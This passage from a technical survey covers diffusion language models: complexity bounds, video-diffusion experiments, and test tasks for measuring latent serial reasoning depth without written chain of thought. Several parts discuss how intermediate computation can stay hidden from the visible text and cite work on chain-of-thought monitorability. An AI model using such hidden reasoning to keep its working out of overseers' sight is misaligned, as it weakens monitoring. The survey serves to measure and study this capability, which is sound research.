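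These results describe what some setting of the weights could do. The construction assumes that the planner always picks the right positions and that the position labels supply facts the network cannot compute itself, such as remainders after division. It also lets the network's vectors grow slowly with the length of the input, while a trained model's vectors have a fixed size. Svete and Sabharwal ran no experiments, and they think the planning behavior is probably hard for transformers to learn.

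### Canvas space and hidden work

A computation like this can stay hidden if its intermediate results do not remain in the text. In the arithmetic example, a model that can replace tokens could write 25 over one of the 5s and finish with only 58 on the canvas. LLaDA cannot do this because it commits tokens permanently. Svete and Sabharwal prove that a model that cannot replace tokens can match one that can, in the same number of steps, if its canvas is T times as large. The model with the larger canvas writes the results of each step in a fresh part of it, so all the working stays visible in the text.

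Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, found the same trade-off in a different way. They show that a diffusion model can run any circuit of depth d in d steps. Each step fills in the outputs of one layer of gates, and the pattern of remaining masks indicates which layer comes next. The canvas needs one position per gate. If the model can also remask or revise tokens it has already written, the space it needs depends instead on the circuit's width, which is the number of gates in its widest layer. For a circuit with 50 layers of 20 gates, that reduces the requirement from 1,000 positions to on the order of 20. The model needs less space because it erases intermediate results, so they are also missing from the final text.

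They also prove that overwriting can reduce the number of steps, using the task of sampling uniformly from all bit strings with an even number of 1s. A model can do this in a constant number of steps if it can remask or revise tokens, but not otherwise.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *LED* that a masked model stays within TC⁰ even with order log N steps. This is compatible with Svete and Sabharwal's result because the *LED* theorem covers models that write text in blocks of constant size, so log N steps produce only about log N tokens. The parallel shortcut for the permutation task needs more space than that, since its first round alone has N/2 products to store.

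Zhou and colleagues prove that models that can rewrite tokens can solve every problem in NC¹, a class that includes the permutation task, with a constant-size workspace and a polynomial number of steps. In the permutation task, the workspace holds the product so far, and each step replaces it with the product that includes the next permutation. A list of 100 permutations takes about 100 steps, and the final canvas shows only the last product, so the earlier ones stay hidden.

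### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that for many important problems, such as simulating physical systems, more parallel computation cannot replace more sequential steps. They also argue that diffusion does not provide those steps. They prove that if a diffusion model with a TC⁰ network can solve a problem with high probability, even with infinitely many denoising steps, the problem is itself in TC⁰. Transformers with a fixed number of layers are TC⁰ networks under the usual assumptions about numerical precision.

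The theorem concerns diffusion over continuous vectors. The training process adds Gaussian noise to a correct answer, and the network learns the score, which is the direction in which a noisy vector becomes more probable most quickly. To generate an answer, the sampler starts from pure noise and follows the score for T steps. The proof begins with a known bound on how far the sampler's output distribution is from the correct one:

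error ≤ c · ( d · (log T)³ / T + ε · √(log T) )

Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the set of correct answers, which measures how many independent ways they can vary. The network's average error in estimating the score is ε, and c is a fixed constant. The argument then has three steps:

1. If d does not grow with the length of the problem and ε is small, some fixed T makes the total error less than one half for problems of every length. The sampler then gives the right answer more often than not.
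2. A fixed number of passes through a constant-depth network is itself a constant-depth computation.
3. Many copies of this computation, each with its own random seed, can run in parallel and take a majority vote. For each input length, some choice of seeds gives the right answer on every input, so fixing those seeds removes the randomness.

The proof shows only that suitable seeds exist, and finding them could take exponential time. The result therefore applies to "non-uniform" TC⁰, a looser version that doesn't require an efficient way to construct the circuits.

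More steps bring the output closer to the distribution that the network has learned, and a fixed number of steps brings it close enough. But the theorem leaves c unspecified, so that number could be ten or ten million, and a model limited to 48 steps could still gain from every one of them.

Liu and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. First, the set of answers may become more complex as problems get longer. If d grows no faster than (log N)ᵏ and the other conditions hold, the limit rises to TCᵏ. With faster growth, the theorem gives no limit of this kind. Second, the network may estimate the score badly. Liu's earlier paper *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (2025) showed that a network that need not match any score can simulate any computer program. The construction steers a point through space like a pinball and uses some of its coordinates as counters.

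*Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) argues that continuous diffusion language models can reach a higher class, TC¹, as looped transformers can. This result concerns what such a model could express with suitable weights, while Liu and colleagues' limit applies only to weights that estimate the score accurately.

### Whether the theorems conflict

The two main results concern different kinds of noise, but Svete and Sabharwal also prove an opposing limit for masked models. If the sampler picks positions uniformly at random and the network has learned every conditional probability perfectly, the model cannot compute anything outside AC⁰, however many steps it takes.

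A random order may put the answer first. A perfect network must then fill it in correctly from the prompt alone, before any intermediate results are written. It must therefore be able to solve the whole problem in one pass, so it doesn't need the remaining steps to find the answer.

The permutation task shows why this does not contradict the results about log N steps. A constant-depth network cannot produce the answer from a blank canvas if the list is long enough. At best it has a 1 in 120 chance of guessing correctly, so its conditional probabilities are not perfect and the limit does not apply. The same network may easily combine neighboring permutations, though. If the sampler fills in those combined pairs first, each later step is easy, and the sampler reaches the answer in log N steps.

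The Serial Scaling theorem has the same structure. It implies that a constant-depth network must estimate the score badly if the task lies outside TC⁰ and has a single correct answer. It does not show that extra steps are useless to a network that estimates the score badly on a hard task. The theorems are compatible, and the assumption behind the pessimistic one fails on the tasks where extra steps could matter.

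In practice, training may or may not produce a network that uses its steps this way. LLaDA's sampler helps because it first fills the positions where the model is most confident, instead of choosing positions at random. Svete and Sabharwal prove that one transformer with a sampler of this type can reproduce any combination of planner and predictor. Liu cites Sudoku experiments by Wewer and colleagues as evidence that diffusion struggles with sequential tasks, but the results also fit this account. Filling in all the digits at once worked for easy puzzles but failed for hard ones, and filling in one digit at a time worked best.

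Filling in confident positions first helps only if the canvas has room for intermediate results. If LLaDA must answer the permutation task with only a single token, it has no pairs to fill in first. It commits its guess in one step, so allowing more denoising steps does not change the answer.

### Bouncing balls in video diffusion

The most direct experimental test of the pessimistic view comes from video models. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how identical balls move in a box without friction. The model receives five frames and generates the rest. With five balls, each collision changes the paths that determine later collisions, so a longer video contains a longer chain of dependent events. A single ball hits only the walls, and a formula gives its position at any time. Single-ball videos of the same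 length therefore serve as a control without this chain.

The study's standard model denoises all future frames together. The comparison model is autoregressive and finishes each group of four frames before starting the next. The main measure is local error. For each generated frame, the researchers take the balls' positions and velocities from the frame five earlier, run an exact simulator forward five frames, and measure how far the generated balls are from the simulated ones. This avoids penalizing a model repeatedly for one early mistake.

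| Balls | Model size | Generation | Local error, 25 frames | Local error, 49 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 867 million | All frames together | 0.670 | 0.883 |
| Five | 867 million | Autoregressive | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Five | 217 million | All frames together | 0.799 | 1.055 |
| Five | 217 million | Autoregressive | 0.664 | 0.739 |
| One | 217 million | All frames together | 0.220 | 0.246 |
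| One | 217 million | Autoregressive | 0.201 | 0.220 |

With five balls, joint denoising gets clearly worse as the video gets longer, while the larger autoregressive model stays level. With one ball, the two methods perform almost equally at both lengths. Intermediate designs perform between the two. On 49-frame videos, the larger model's error drops from 0.883 to 0.716 when it denoises three groups of frames at a time, and to 0.620 when it denoises two.

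Extra denoising steps did not close the gap. For the larger model on 49-frame videos, the error fell from 0.991 with 10 steps to 0.931 with 20 and 0.883 with 50, then rose to 0.889 with 100 and 0.916 with 200. Adding layers helped more than making them wider. A model with 30 narrow layers had an error of 1.172, compared with 1.466 for a model with 10 wide layers that used about the same amount of computation.

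Diaz Chao and colleagues explain the result with a simpler version of the Serial Scaling argument. If the starting frames determine the future completely, there is only one correct video, w₀. Its noisy version at noise level σ is w = √(1 − σ²) · w₀ + σz, where z is random noise. The exact score s then points straight at the correct video, and rearranging its formula gives

w₀ = (σ² · s + w) / √(1 − σ²)

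One evaluation of a perfect network is therefore enough to recover the entire future, so further steps cannot add to what the network has already computed. Like the other limits, this one assumes a perfect score. The trained models made errors, so their scores were imperfect, and the formula alone does not explain why extra steps failed to help them. The researchers argue that a sufficiently good approximation leads to the same limit.

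Going from 10 steps to 50 reduced the error by 3 percent on 25-frame videos and by 11 percent on 49-frame videos, so extra steps helped somewhat more when the chain was longer. But longer videos also have more content to denoise, which could produce the same pattern. Step counts for the single-ball videos could have separated the two explanations, but the study doesn't give them.

The single-ball control is also less clear on global error, the average distance from the true positions. At 49 frames, this error is 1.417 for joint denoising and 0.471 for autoregressive generation, even though no balls collide. With five balls, the same small models have errors of 2.923 and 2.798, perhaps because both models' predictions are far from the true paths by then. The evidence that collisions cause the gap therefore depends on the local measure. The result on that measure held when the researchers repeated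 the training with three random seeds and when they made the walls change the balls' speed at random.

These findings apply only partly to text. The video models work on continuous values and never commit part of a video early while denoising it jointly. LLaDA does commit tokens, and later passes can use them as intermediate results. Self-conditioning gives DiffusionGemma another way to build on earlier passes. Continuous diffusion language models are the closest counterparts to the video models.

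The task also differs from a test of hidden reasoning because a correct video displays every collision. The model has to output all the intermediate states, much like a language model that writes out its reasoning. The experiment tests whether denoising steps add sequential depth, and for these models, steps beyond 50 added very little. A text model that must give only the final answer has even less room for intermediate results.

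### The predicted curves

Diaz Chao and colleagues varied both the number of steps and the length of the chain, but only for video. The theorems let us predict the plot of accuracy against steps for a text model on tasks of different depth. Suppose the prompt contains k tables, each mapping every digit to another digit. The model must look up a given digit in the first table, look up the result in the second, and so on, and write only the last digit. Suppose also that one denoising step can do one lookup or combine two neighboring tables into one.

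Under the Serial Scaling theorem, accuracy may rise over the first few denoising steps as the sampler becomes more precise, but it then levels off at a number of steps that does not depend on the task depth k. On chains too long for the network, accuracy stays near chance however many steps are used. LLaDA should show the same pattern when the canvas has room only for the answer.

In Svete and Sabharwal's construction, the number of denoising steps grows logarithmically with task depth k. The model combines the tables in pairs until one remains, then does a single lookup, so doubling k adds one step.

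A model that follows a chain of k lookups one at a time needs k denoising steps, so the number of steps grows linearly with task depth. Jiang and colleagues' construction needs k steps when the circuit for the task has one layer per lookup. A model that keeps a single running result and overwrites it after each lookup also needs k steps.

| Lookups in the chain | Steps needed, flat | Steps needed, logarithmic | Steps needed, linear |
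|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The same at every length, if the network can do the task | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | As above | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | As above | 5 | 16 |
| 32 | As above | 6 | 32 |
| 64 | As above | 7 | 64 |

Testing a single value of k cannot distinguish the logarithmic curve from the linear one, because in both cases accuracy rises from chance to a high level once the model has enough steps. The two curves differ in how quickly the number of steps needed grows with k. With DiffusionGemma's maximum of 48 steps, a model that follows the chain in order would fail at 64 lookups, while one that combines tables would need fewer than 48 steps.

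The faster method is limited by space, however. Its first round of combining turns 64 tables into 32, which need 320 positions at one token per digit, more than the 256 in DiffusionGemma's canvas. The self-conditioning vectors might hold some of this information, but the theorems about masked models do not cover them. Following the chain in order requires room for only one digit, so a model could switch to that method as the chain gets longer.

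The logarithmic curve also affects how to count depth, because a model that answers a 64-lookup question by combining tables performs only seven dependent steps. An effective latent serial depth of 64 would be a large overestimate. A flat curve could mean either that the bottleneck cannot carry intermediate results, or that it can but the model did not learn to use it in training.

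## Test tasks whose serial depth is known

To interpret a step ablation, an experimenter needs tasks with a known number of dependent steps between the question and the answer. Ordinary benchmarks do not supply that number. One grade-school math problem may take three steps and another eight, and the answers do not show how many each took. Researchers therefore build artificial tasks in which they can set the number of steps.

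A good task lets the experimenter change serial depth and nothing else. Longer chains usually come with longer prompts, which are harder for other reasons, such as having more material to search. The prompt should therefore stay the same length at every depth, ideally with only one number changing.

The answer should be a single token. If it had several, extra denoising steps could raise accuracy merely by reducing factorization error. A one-token answer also leaves no room to write down intermediate results.

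The chain should be the only route to the answer. Few tasks fully meet this condition, so the experimenter has to know the other routes and how long they take.

### Pointer chasing

In pointer chasing, the prompt contains a table that leads from each entry to another, a starting entry and a number of hops. For example:

A→E, B→G, C→H, D→B, E→D, F→A, G→C, H→F

Four hops from A lead through E, D and B to the answer, G. The experimenter changes the depth by changing only the number of hops.

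This table forms a single loop through all eight letters. If A led back to itself after two hops, the answer would be A for two, four or six hops, and a model could skip most of the chain. A single loop still has one shortcut, because seven hops forward from A reach the same letter as one hop backward. The number of hops should therefore be at most half the number of entries in the table, so a chain of 32 hops needs at least 64 entries.

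The loop also lets a partly successful model score higher by guessing. A model that can follow only two hops from A can rule out A, E and D. If it then guesses among the other five letters, it is right 20 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a guess among all eight.

A model can also solve the task in fewer rounds than hops by combining tables. Here it can work out where two hops lead from every letter, use that to find where four hops lead, and then look up A. This takes three rounds instead of four.

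### Permutation composition

Theorists call the permutation task the S₅ word problem, where S₅ is the set of all 120 permutations of five objects. If the objects are five cups in a row, a permutation can be written as five digits, where the first digit is the new position of the cup in position 1, the second is the new position of the cup in position 2, and so on. For example, the list could be 23451, 21345, 12354, 32145.

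A model working from left to right combines the first two permutations into 13452, combines that with the third to get 13542, and combines that with the fourth to get 31542. This takes three compositions in sequence, because each one after the first needs the previous result. Alternatively, the model can finish in two rounds by combining the first pair into 13452 and the last pair into 32154 at the same time, then combining those two results into 31542.

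The difference in serial depth between composing permutations in sequence and composing them in pairs grows with the length of the list. Sixteen permutations take 15 compositions in sequence but only four rounds in pairs, with eight compositions in the first round, then four, two and one.

The full answer has five digits. To get a one-token answer, the experimenter can ask only where the cup that started in position 1 ends up, which here is position 3. This raises the chance that a blind guess is right to 20 percent, but it also removes a shortcut. Every permutation is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps produce it. By counting the odd permutations in the list, a model can work out whether the overall result is even or odd without composing anything, which cuts the 120 candidates for the full answer to 60. The count gives no information about where a single cup ends up.

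The experimenter can keep the prompt the same length by always listing 16 permutations and asking about the effect of the first *k*. Padding a shorter list with permutations that move nothing would work less well, because a model could learn to skip them. The task uses five cups because a fixed number of counting stages gives the answer for a list of any length when there are four or fewer.

### Iterated modular arithmetic

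Here the model starts with a number and applies a series of rules, keeping only the remainder after division by some fixed number. With 7 as the divisor and 3 as the start, the rules might be:

1. Multiply by 2 and add 5.
2. Multiply by 3 and add 1.
3. Multiply by 5 and add 3.
4. Multiply by 4 and add 2.

The number goes from 3 to 4, 6, 5 and finally 1. The rules can also be combined in pairs. Rules 1 and 2 together multiply by 6 and add 2, and rules 3 and 4 together multiply by 6. All four together are equivalent to adding 5, which turns 3 into 8, or 1 modulo 7.

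The rules need to mix multiplication and addition, because if every rule only added a number, the model could sum all the additions at once. With 10 as the divisor, multiplying by 5 always leaves a remainder of 0 or 5, which loses most of what the earlier rules did, so a model could ignore much of the chain. A prime divisor avoids this problem, as long as no rule multiplies by a multiple of it.

Lookup tables lose information in the same way if two entries give the same result. A table that maps each of the ten digits to a random digit produces only about 6.5 different digits on average. After many such tables, the starting digit hardly affects the answer, so each table should produce every digit exactly once.

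### Multi-hop fact recall

Unlike the tasks above, multi-hop fact recall requires facts that are not in the prompt, so the model has to supply them from memory. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used questions such as what the state flower is of the Nth state to join the US, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod, so the question takes three hops.

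This task is closer to ordinary use, but its depth is less certain. A model may have learned the flower of the 37th state as a single fact, which would remove a hop. Greenblatt excluded phrases such as "17th US president" because they are so common that a model can treat them as another name for Andrew Johnson.

### Two depth values for each task

A task's serial depth depends on how the model solves it. The table gives the number of rounds needed to work through the chain in order and to combine neighboring parts in pairs.

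| Task | Rounds in order | Rounds in pairs | What the pairwise method has to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer chasing, 16 hops, 32 entries | 16 | 5 | A new table of 32 entries in each doubling |
| Permutation composition, 16 permutations, full result | 15 | 4 | Eight permutations, or 40 digits, after the first round |
| Permutation composition, 16 permutations, one cup | 16 | 5 | The same |
| Modular arithmetic, 16 rules | 16 | 5 | Eight rules, or 16 numbers, after the first round |
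| Fact recall, 3 hops | 3 | 2, if the network can merge two facts | The merged fact for every possible intermediate answer |

Experimenters can use the last column to tell the two methods apart, because the pairwise method needs much more room for pointer chasing than for modular arithmetic. If a model needs far fewer rounds for 16 arithmetic rules than for 16 hops, it may be combining rules, although arithmetic and lookups may also differ in difficulty.

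A task without a pairwise method would help, and the Collatz sequence comes close. Each step halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds 1, so 6 leads to 3, 10, 5 and 16. There is no obvious compact way to merge many steps, because each number determines the next operation.

### A matched task without the chain

Extra denoising steps can improve accuracy for reasons other than depth. To measure this effect, the experimenter needs a control task with the same operations and the same amount of text, but in which no operation depends on another.

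For modular arithmetic, the control can use the same four rules but supply a separate starting number for each, such as 3, 1, 4 and 2, so that no rule depends on the result of another. The results are 4, 4, 2 and 3. The model adds them and gives the remainder after division by 7, which is 6.

To match the control, the chain version should include three unused numbers, so that the prompts are equally long, and end in the same kind of sum. In the earlier example, the results along the chain are 4, 6, 5 and 1, and their sum leaves a remainder of 2. The starting numbers in the control have to be random. If the experimenter copied them from the chain as 3, 4, 6 and 5, the prompt would already contain the first three results, and the model would have to calculate only the last one.

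If extra denoising steps help both versions equally, they are probably not adding sequential depth. If they help only the chain, and help more as it gets longer, dependence is the likely reason. Diaz Chao and colleagues' single-ball videos serve the same purpose, though they contain fewer moving objects than the five-ball videos.

Greenblatt tried a similar comparison for fact recall. In the parallel version, models added the answers to N separate questions, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Models did better at this than at N-hop questions, but by less than Greenblatt had expected. The comparison is informative, but the two tasks are only loosely matched, because adding large numbers causes its own errors. On sums of six facts, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75 percent of the time.

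A variant of the sum task measures how much a single dependent hop lowers accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave the sum of two facts correctly 85.7 percent of the time, but it answered correctly only 7.3 percent of the time when it had to name the element with that atomic number instead. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89 to 36 percent. The harder question set leaves out facts about atomic numbers, but this slight difference is unlikely to explain such large drops.

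### Memorized answers

A model may answer a multi-hop question correctly without working through the hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model whose training data often places the actor's name near "United States" can get this right by association. They therefore removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

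*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes a stricter method. In its 2024 experiments, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models were trained on invented facts that they could not have seen combined anywhere. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the connection, but could succeed when one was real. Facts that a model learns late and in isolation may be harder to chain, so a failure on invented facts does not rule out chaining familiar ones.

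Generating new random tables for every question and putting them in the prompt avoids both problems, because the model has nothing to memorize and can see all the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 the relevant facts as tables and repeated the problem and the tables in the prompt. The model solved every question with two or three hops and more than 75 percent of those with four. When the facts had to come from memory, every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions. A hop from memory thus seems to be much harder than a lookup in the prompt, so a depth of four in one task is not equivalent to a depth of four in another.

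### Keeping the working out of the response

An autoregressive model that must begin with the answer cannot use reasoning it writes afterward. Greenblatt accepted only responses that gave the answer immediately or after a stock opening such as "answer:". The models almost never used such openings.

A diffusion model needs a stricter rule, because DiffusionGemma can put its answer first and still correct it using reasoning it writes further along the canvas, as it did when counting square numbers. The experimenter should turn off the model's thinking mode and reject any response that contains more than the answer. The whole response should also fit on one canvas. Engels and colleagues recommend studying single canvases because the model behaves more like an autoregressive one over several.

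DiffusionGemma also reads the prompt in a separate pass before denoising. That pass could follow some of the hops or merge parts of the table, leaving a shorter chain for the denoising steps. It runs once regardless of the step budget, so it cannot by itself make accuracy rise with more steps. Placing the starting entry after the table limits how far the pass can follow the chain, because positions in the prompt cannot use later ones.

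Text without content can help a model too. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, and this filler raised accuracy considerably:

| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Filler tokens give an autoregressive model more positions for parallel computation, but they do not add sequential depth, because they are fixed in advance and cannot carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

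If DiffusionGemma's answer takes up one position on the canvas, the other 255 end up as padding. Until then, the model can use them to store intermediate results and carry them from step to step, which counts toward effective latent serial depth. But the spare positions also let the model do more work in parallel, so they could raise accuracy without a longer serial chain.

An experimenter can separate the two effects by varying the number of spare positions and the number of steps independently. LLaDA's users can choose the canvas length directly. With DiffusionGemma, the experimenter would have to reset the spare positions, including their self-conditioning vectors, to padding before every pass. If accuracy on the chain then falls, the model was probably using those positions for some of the computation. The matched control needs the same treatment, because the model did not see such canvases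 in training and may do worse on any task.

### What autoregressive models manage without written reasoning

A long hidden chain in a diffusion model is more notable if an autoregressive model cannot do the same task in one pass. Greenblatt's results are a useful baseline for fact recall. The questions start from a fact with a whole-number answer, such as an age or an atomic number, and use that number to look up an element, a state or an award winner. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time, and no question uses the same type of lookup twice.

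Missing knowledge does not explain the failures. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single hops correctly, so it would answer about 99 percent of two-hop questions correctly if errors on separate hops were independent. It instead did worse than Opus 4, which answered 31 percent correctly even with filler. When Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning, it answered 96.8 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly.

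The older GPT-4 scored 9.7 percent with two hops and 3.9 percent with three. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's response and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. When two-hop questions used better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent. Experiments that compare depths should therefore use the same facts at each depth.

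Gould and colleagues took a broader approach in *Think Fast* (2026), estimating models' time horizons without chain of thought (no-CoT). A model's 50 percent no-CoT horizon is how long people need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3.0 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes.

In September, the same group tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks, telling the model to give its answer as the first token (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, 2026). Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them, so the suite had too few hard tasks to estimate the horizon precisely. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to 18.7 minutes. Their best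 guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

A time horizon is a poor substitute for serial depth. A task may take a person half an hour because it has many independent parts, which a network can process in parallel. The suite's N-hop lookup task is more relevant. GPT-5.5 answered 63 percent of the questions correctly, while Astra answered all 1,000 correctly, with chains of up to ten hops. But Astra scored only 31 percent on sudoku and 15 percent on KenKen, another number puzzle, so its success on lookups did not extend to every task that seems to need many steps.

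Adding 500 counting tokens as filler raised Astra's accuracy on competition math by 12.4 percentage points, but adding ten filler tokens lowered its score on one test of strategic scheming by 14.2 points. Astra already had a perfect score on the lookup task, so filler could not improve it.

According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, however, Astra uses recurrent depth, running some layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it is not a clean example of what a model can do in one pass. Its ten hops could be ten lookups in order or as few as four rounds of combining hops.

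These baselines depend on the base model's perplexity as well as its architecture. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reasoning without a chain of thought improves with lower perplexity and with some architectural changes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for a strong link between perplexity and this kind of reasoning.

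Differences in training complicate comparisons between diffusion models and autoregressive ones. DiffusionGemma's natural baseline is Gemma 4 26B A4B, but the retraining may have changed how well the network predicts text as well as how it generates it. Either change could cause a difference between the two models on a ten-hop task. Varying the step budget of one model is a cleaner test because the weights stay the same.

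### Results for diffusion language models

Engels and colleagues list multi-hop recall and no-CoT time horizons as open problems for DiffusionGemma. No results from either test on DiffusionGemma had been found by early December 2026.

*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning?* comes closest to using tasks of known serial depth. It includes multi-step problems in which the model computes a value and then transforms it, along with counting, hard arithmetic and trick questions. DiffusionGemma tended to settle its answer later on problems that language models had rated as harder. But these ratings don't measure serial depth, since a problem can be hard because it involves large numbers or a misleading phrase. The model could also write out its reasoning on the canvas, so settling later doesn't show that it was working through a hidden chain of steps.

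In Engels and colleagues' case studies, DiffusionGemma sometimes solved the Fibonacci-like "Gold" task, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not solve without a chain of thought. This result, from a single task, suggests that repeated passes can help with hidden intermediate results, although most of the numbers in the chain stay visible in the response.

On a Collatz sequence, DiffusionGemma could not guess more than one number ahead. This is consistent with the model having to work through the sequence in order, and with there being no obvious way to merge steps. Because the model wrote every number down, the result concerns the order in which it fills the canvas, not its latent depth. To test hidden computation with the same task, an experimenter could give the model a starting number and ask only for the tenth number after it.

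## Varying the number of denoising steps

The most direct form of step ablation gives a model fewer denoising steps and records which questions it then gets wrong. An experimenter does this with a sweep, which repeats the same test at a series of step budgets:

1. Fix the model's weights, the prompts, the canvas length and the decoding rule, which determines which positions the sampler fills at each step.
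2. Generate questions at several serial depths, such as chains of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 lookups, along with matched control questions that contain no chain.
3. Run every question at every step budget, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 48 steps, with the same random seeds.
4. Plot accuracy against the step budget, with a separate curve for each depth.

If the model needs its passes to work through the chain, the curves for longer chains will rise at larger budgets, and the control curves will not shift in the same way. Each point needs enough questions to show such a shift. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points.

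DiffusionGemma's sampler usually stops early, after about 12 steps, so budgets of 24 and 48 would often give the same number of passes. The experimenter should turn off early stopping for the sweep and study it separately.

LLaDA can be used to check the setup. Suppose its canvas has one masked position for a one-token answer and padding everywhere else, and the sampler always takes the most probable token. Extra passes then only repeat the same calculation, so accuracy should be the same at every step budget. If accuracy rises with more steps, something other than the answer token is changing between passes, such as a spare position that holds intermediate work.

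### More tokens per step

When the model has to write more than one token, the number of steps determines both how many sequential passes it makes and how many tokens it fills in per pass. On a canvas of 256 positions, LLaDA fills one position per step with 256 steps and 32 per step with 8 steps. Using fewer steps removes sequential passes, but it also increases factorization error, because the sampler chooses the tokens within a step independently.

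*Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Ringel, Ali and Romano, 2026) illustrates the problem with the expression "1 + blank = blank". Suppose the first blank is equally likely to be 2 or 3, so the second should be 3 or 4. A sampler that fills both blanks in one step draws each digit separately, so half of its sums are wrong, such as 1 + 2 = 4. Filling one blank per step raises accuracy from 50 to 100 percent, even though a single pass can easily add 1 to a digit.

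Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelBench*, measure how strongly output tokens depend on each other with a quantity known as conditional total correlation:

C(Y | X) = Σ H(yᵢ | X) − H(Y | X)

X is the prompt, Y is the whole output, yᵢ is one of its tokens, and H is entropy. In the example above, each blank has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, because the first digit determines the second. The total correlation is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

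If a model fills the whole output in one step, the gap between its distribution and the correct one is at least C(Y | X), however well it has learned the task. With more steps, the minimum gap is the sum over steps of the correlation among the tokens filled in each step, given the tokens already on the canvas. Kang and colleagues prove that the best achievable minimum never rises as steps are added, and that it reaches zero when the model fills one token per step.

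Shuffling a list shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model that has learned the task perfectly has to write four names in random order, with each name appearing once:

| Steps | Names per step | Chance of a valid list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24/256, or 9.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% |

The model only has to avoid repeating a name, but a plot of these results would look like one from a model working through a chain of four operations.

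Two other tasks in *ParallelBench* separate this effect from ordinary difficulty. In Replace Index, the model replaces the name at a given position in a list, so there is a single correct output and the total correlation is zero. In Replace Random, the model replaces any one name of its choice, and the output tokens depend on each other because exactly one name must change.

Kang and colleagues tested LLaDA 1.5, a later version of LLaDA, on lists of three to six names. At one token per step, it was nearly perfect on Replace Random but scored below 50 percent on Replace Index. With more tokens per step, accuracy on Replace Index held steady, while accuracy on Replace Random fell quickly. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on Replace Index to nearly 100 percent, and it stayed high when the model wrote several tokens at once. Accuracy on Replace Random and shuffling still fell, so a lack of skill does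 not explain the decline on those tasks.

The commercial diffusion model Mercury has the same weakness. It was nearly perfect at reversing lists of 5 to 20 names, but its accuracy at shuffling dropped sharply as the lists grew. Autoregressive models did better at shuffling than at reversing.

Pointer chasing and the other tasks of known depth have a single correct answer, but a model that is uncertain of that answer can still make factorization errors. Suppose it assigns a probability of one half each to "58" and "63" as the answer to an arithmetic chain. If it samples both digits in one step, half of its answers will be "53" or "68", to which it assigned no probability. Models are likely to be less certain about longer chains, so this error can grow with task depth and look much like the effect the experiment is meant to detect. One-token answers avoid this error because they have no second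 digit that could conflict with the first.

For tasks that need longer outputs, the experimenter can fix the order in which the model commits positions, because a confidence-based sampler may choose a different order at each step budget. A smaller budget can still put more tokens in each step, so a cleaner design also fixes which tokens the sampler commits together and varies only the number of passes between commits. These extra passes can advance the computation in a model with self-conditioning, but they change nothing in LLaDA.

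Ringel and colleagues offer a way to choose groups of tokens that are safe to commit together. They define the dependence of one position on another as the average change in the first position's predicted distribution when the token at the second becomes known. Calculating this exactly takes an extra pass for every masked position, so they trained a small network to estimate it from the model's final-layer states. Their sampler adds positions to a group until the total dependence reaches a limit. If the dependence values are exact and the influence of several tokens is at most the sum of their separate influences, a limit of 0.05 means joint and independent sampling can be made to agree at least 95 percent of the time. On Dream, the method was 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as generating one token per step, with accuracy similar to or better than that of competing methods.

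### The information in the text

The number of steps a model needs can also depend on how predictable its text is. Many samplers do not commit a fixed number of tokens per step. They commit every token in which the model is confident enough, so the number of steps varies from text to text. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bits to Rounds*, prove a lower bound on that number for samplers that commit a token only if

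(1 + k)(1 − p) ≤ f

Here k is the number of tokens committed in the step, p is the model's confidence in the token, and f is a setting of at most 1, with smaller values making the sampler stricter. With f = 0.5, committing four tokens in a step requires a confidence of at least 0.9 in each, and committing nine requires at least 0.95.

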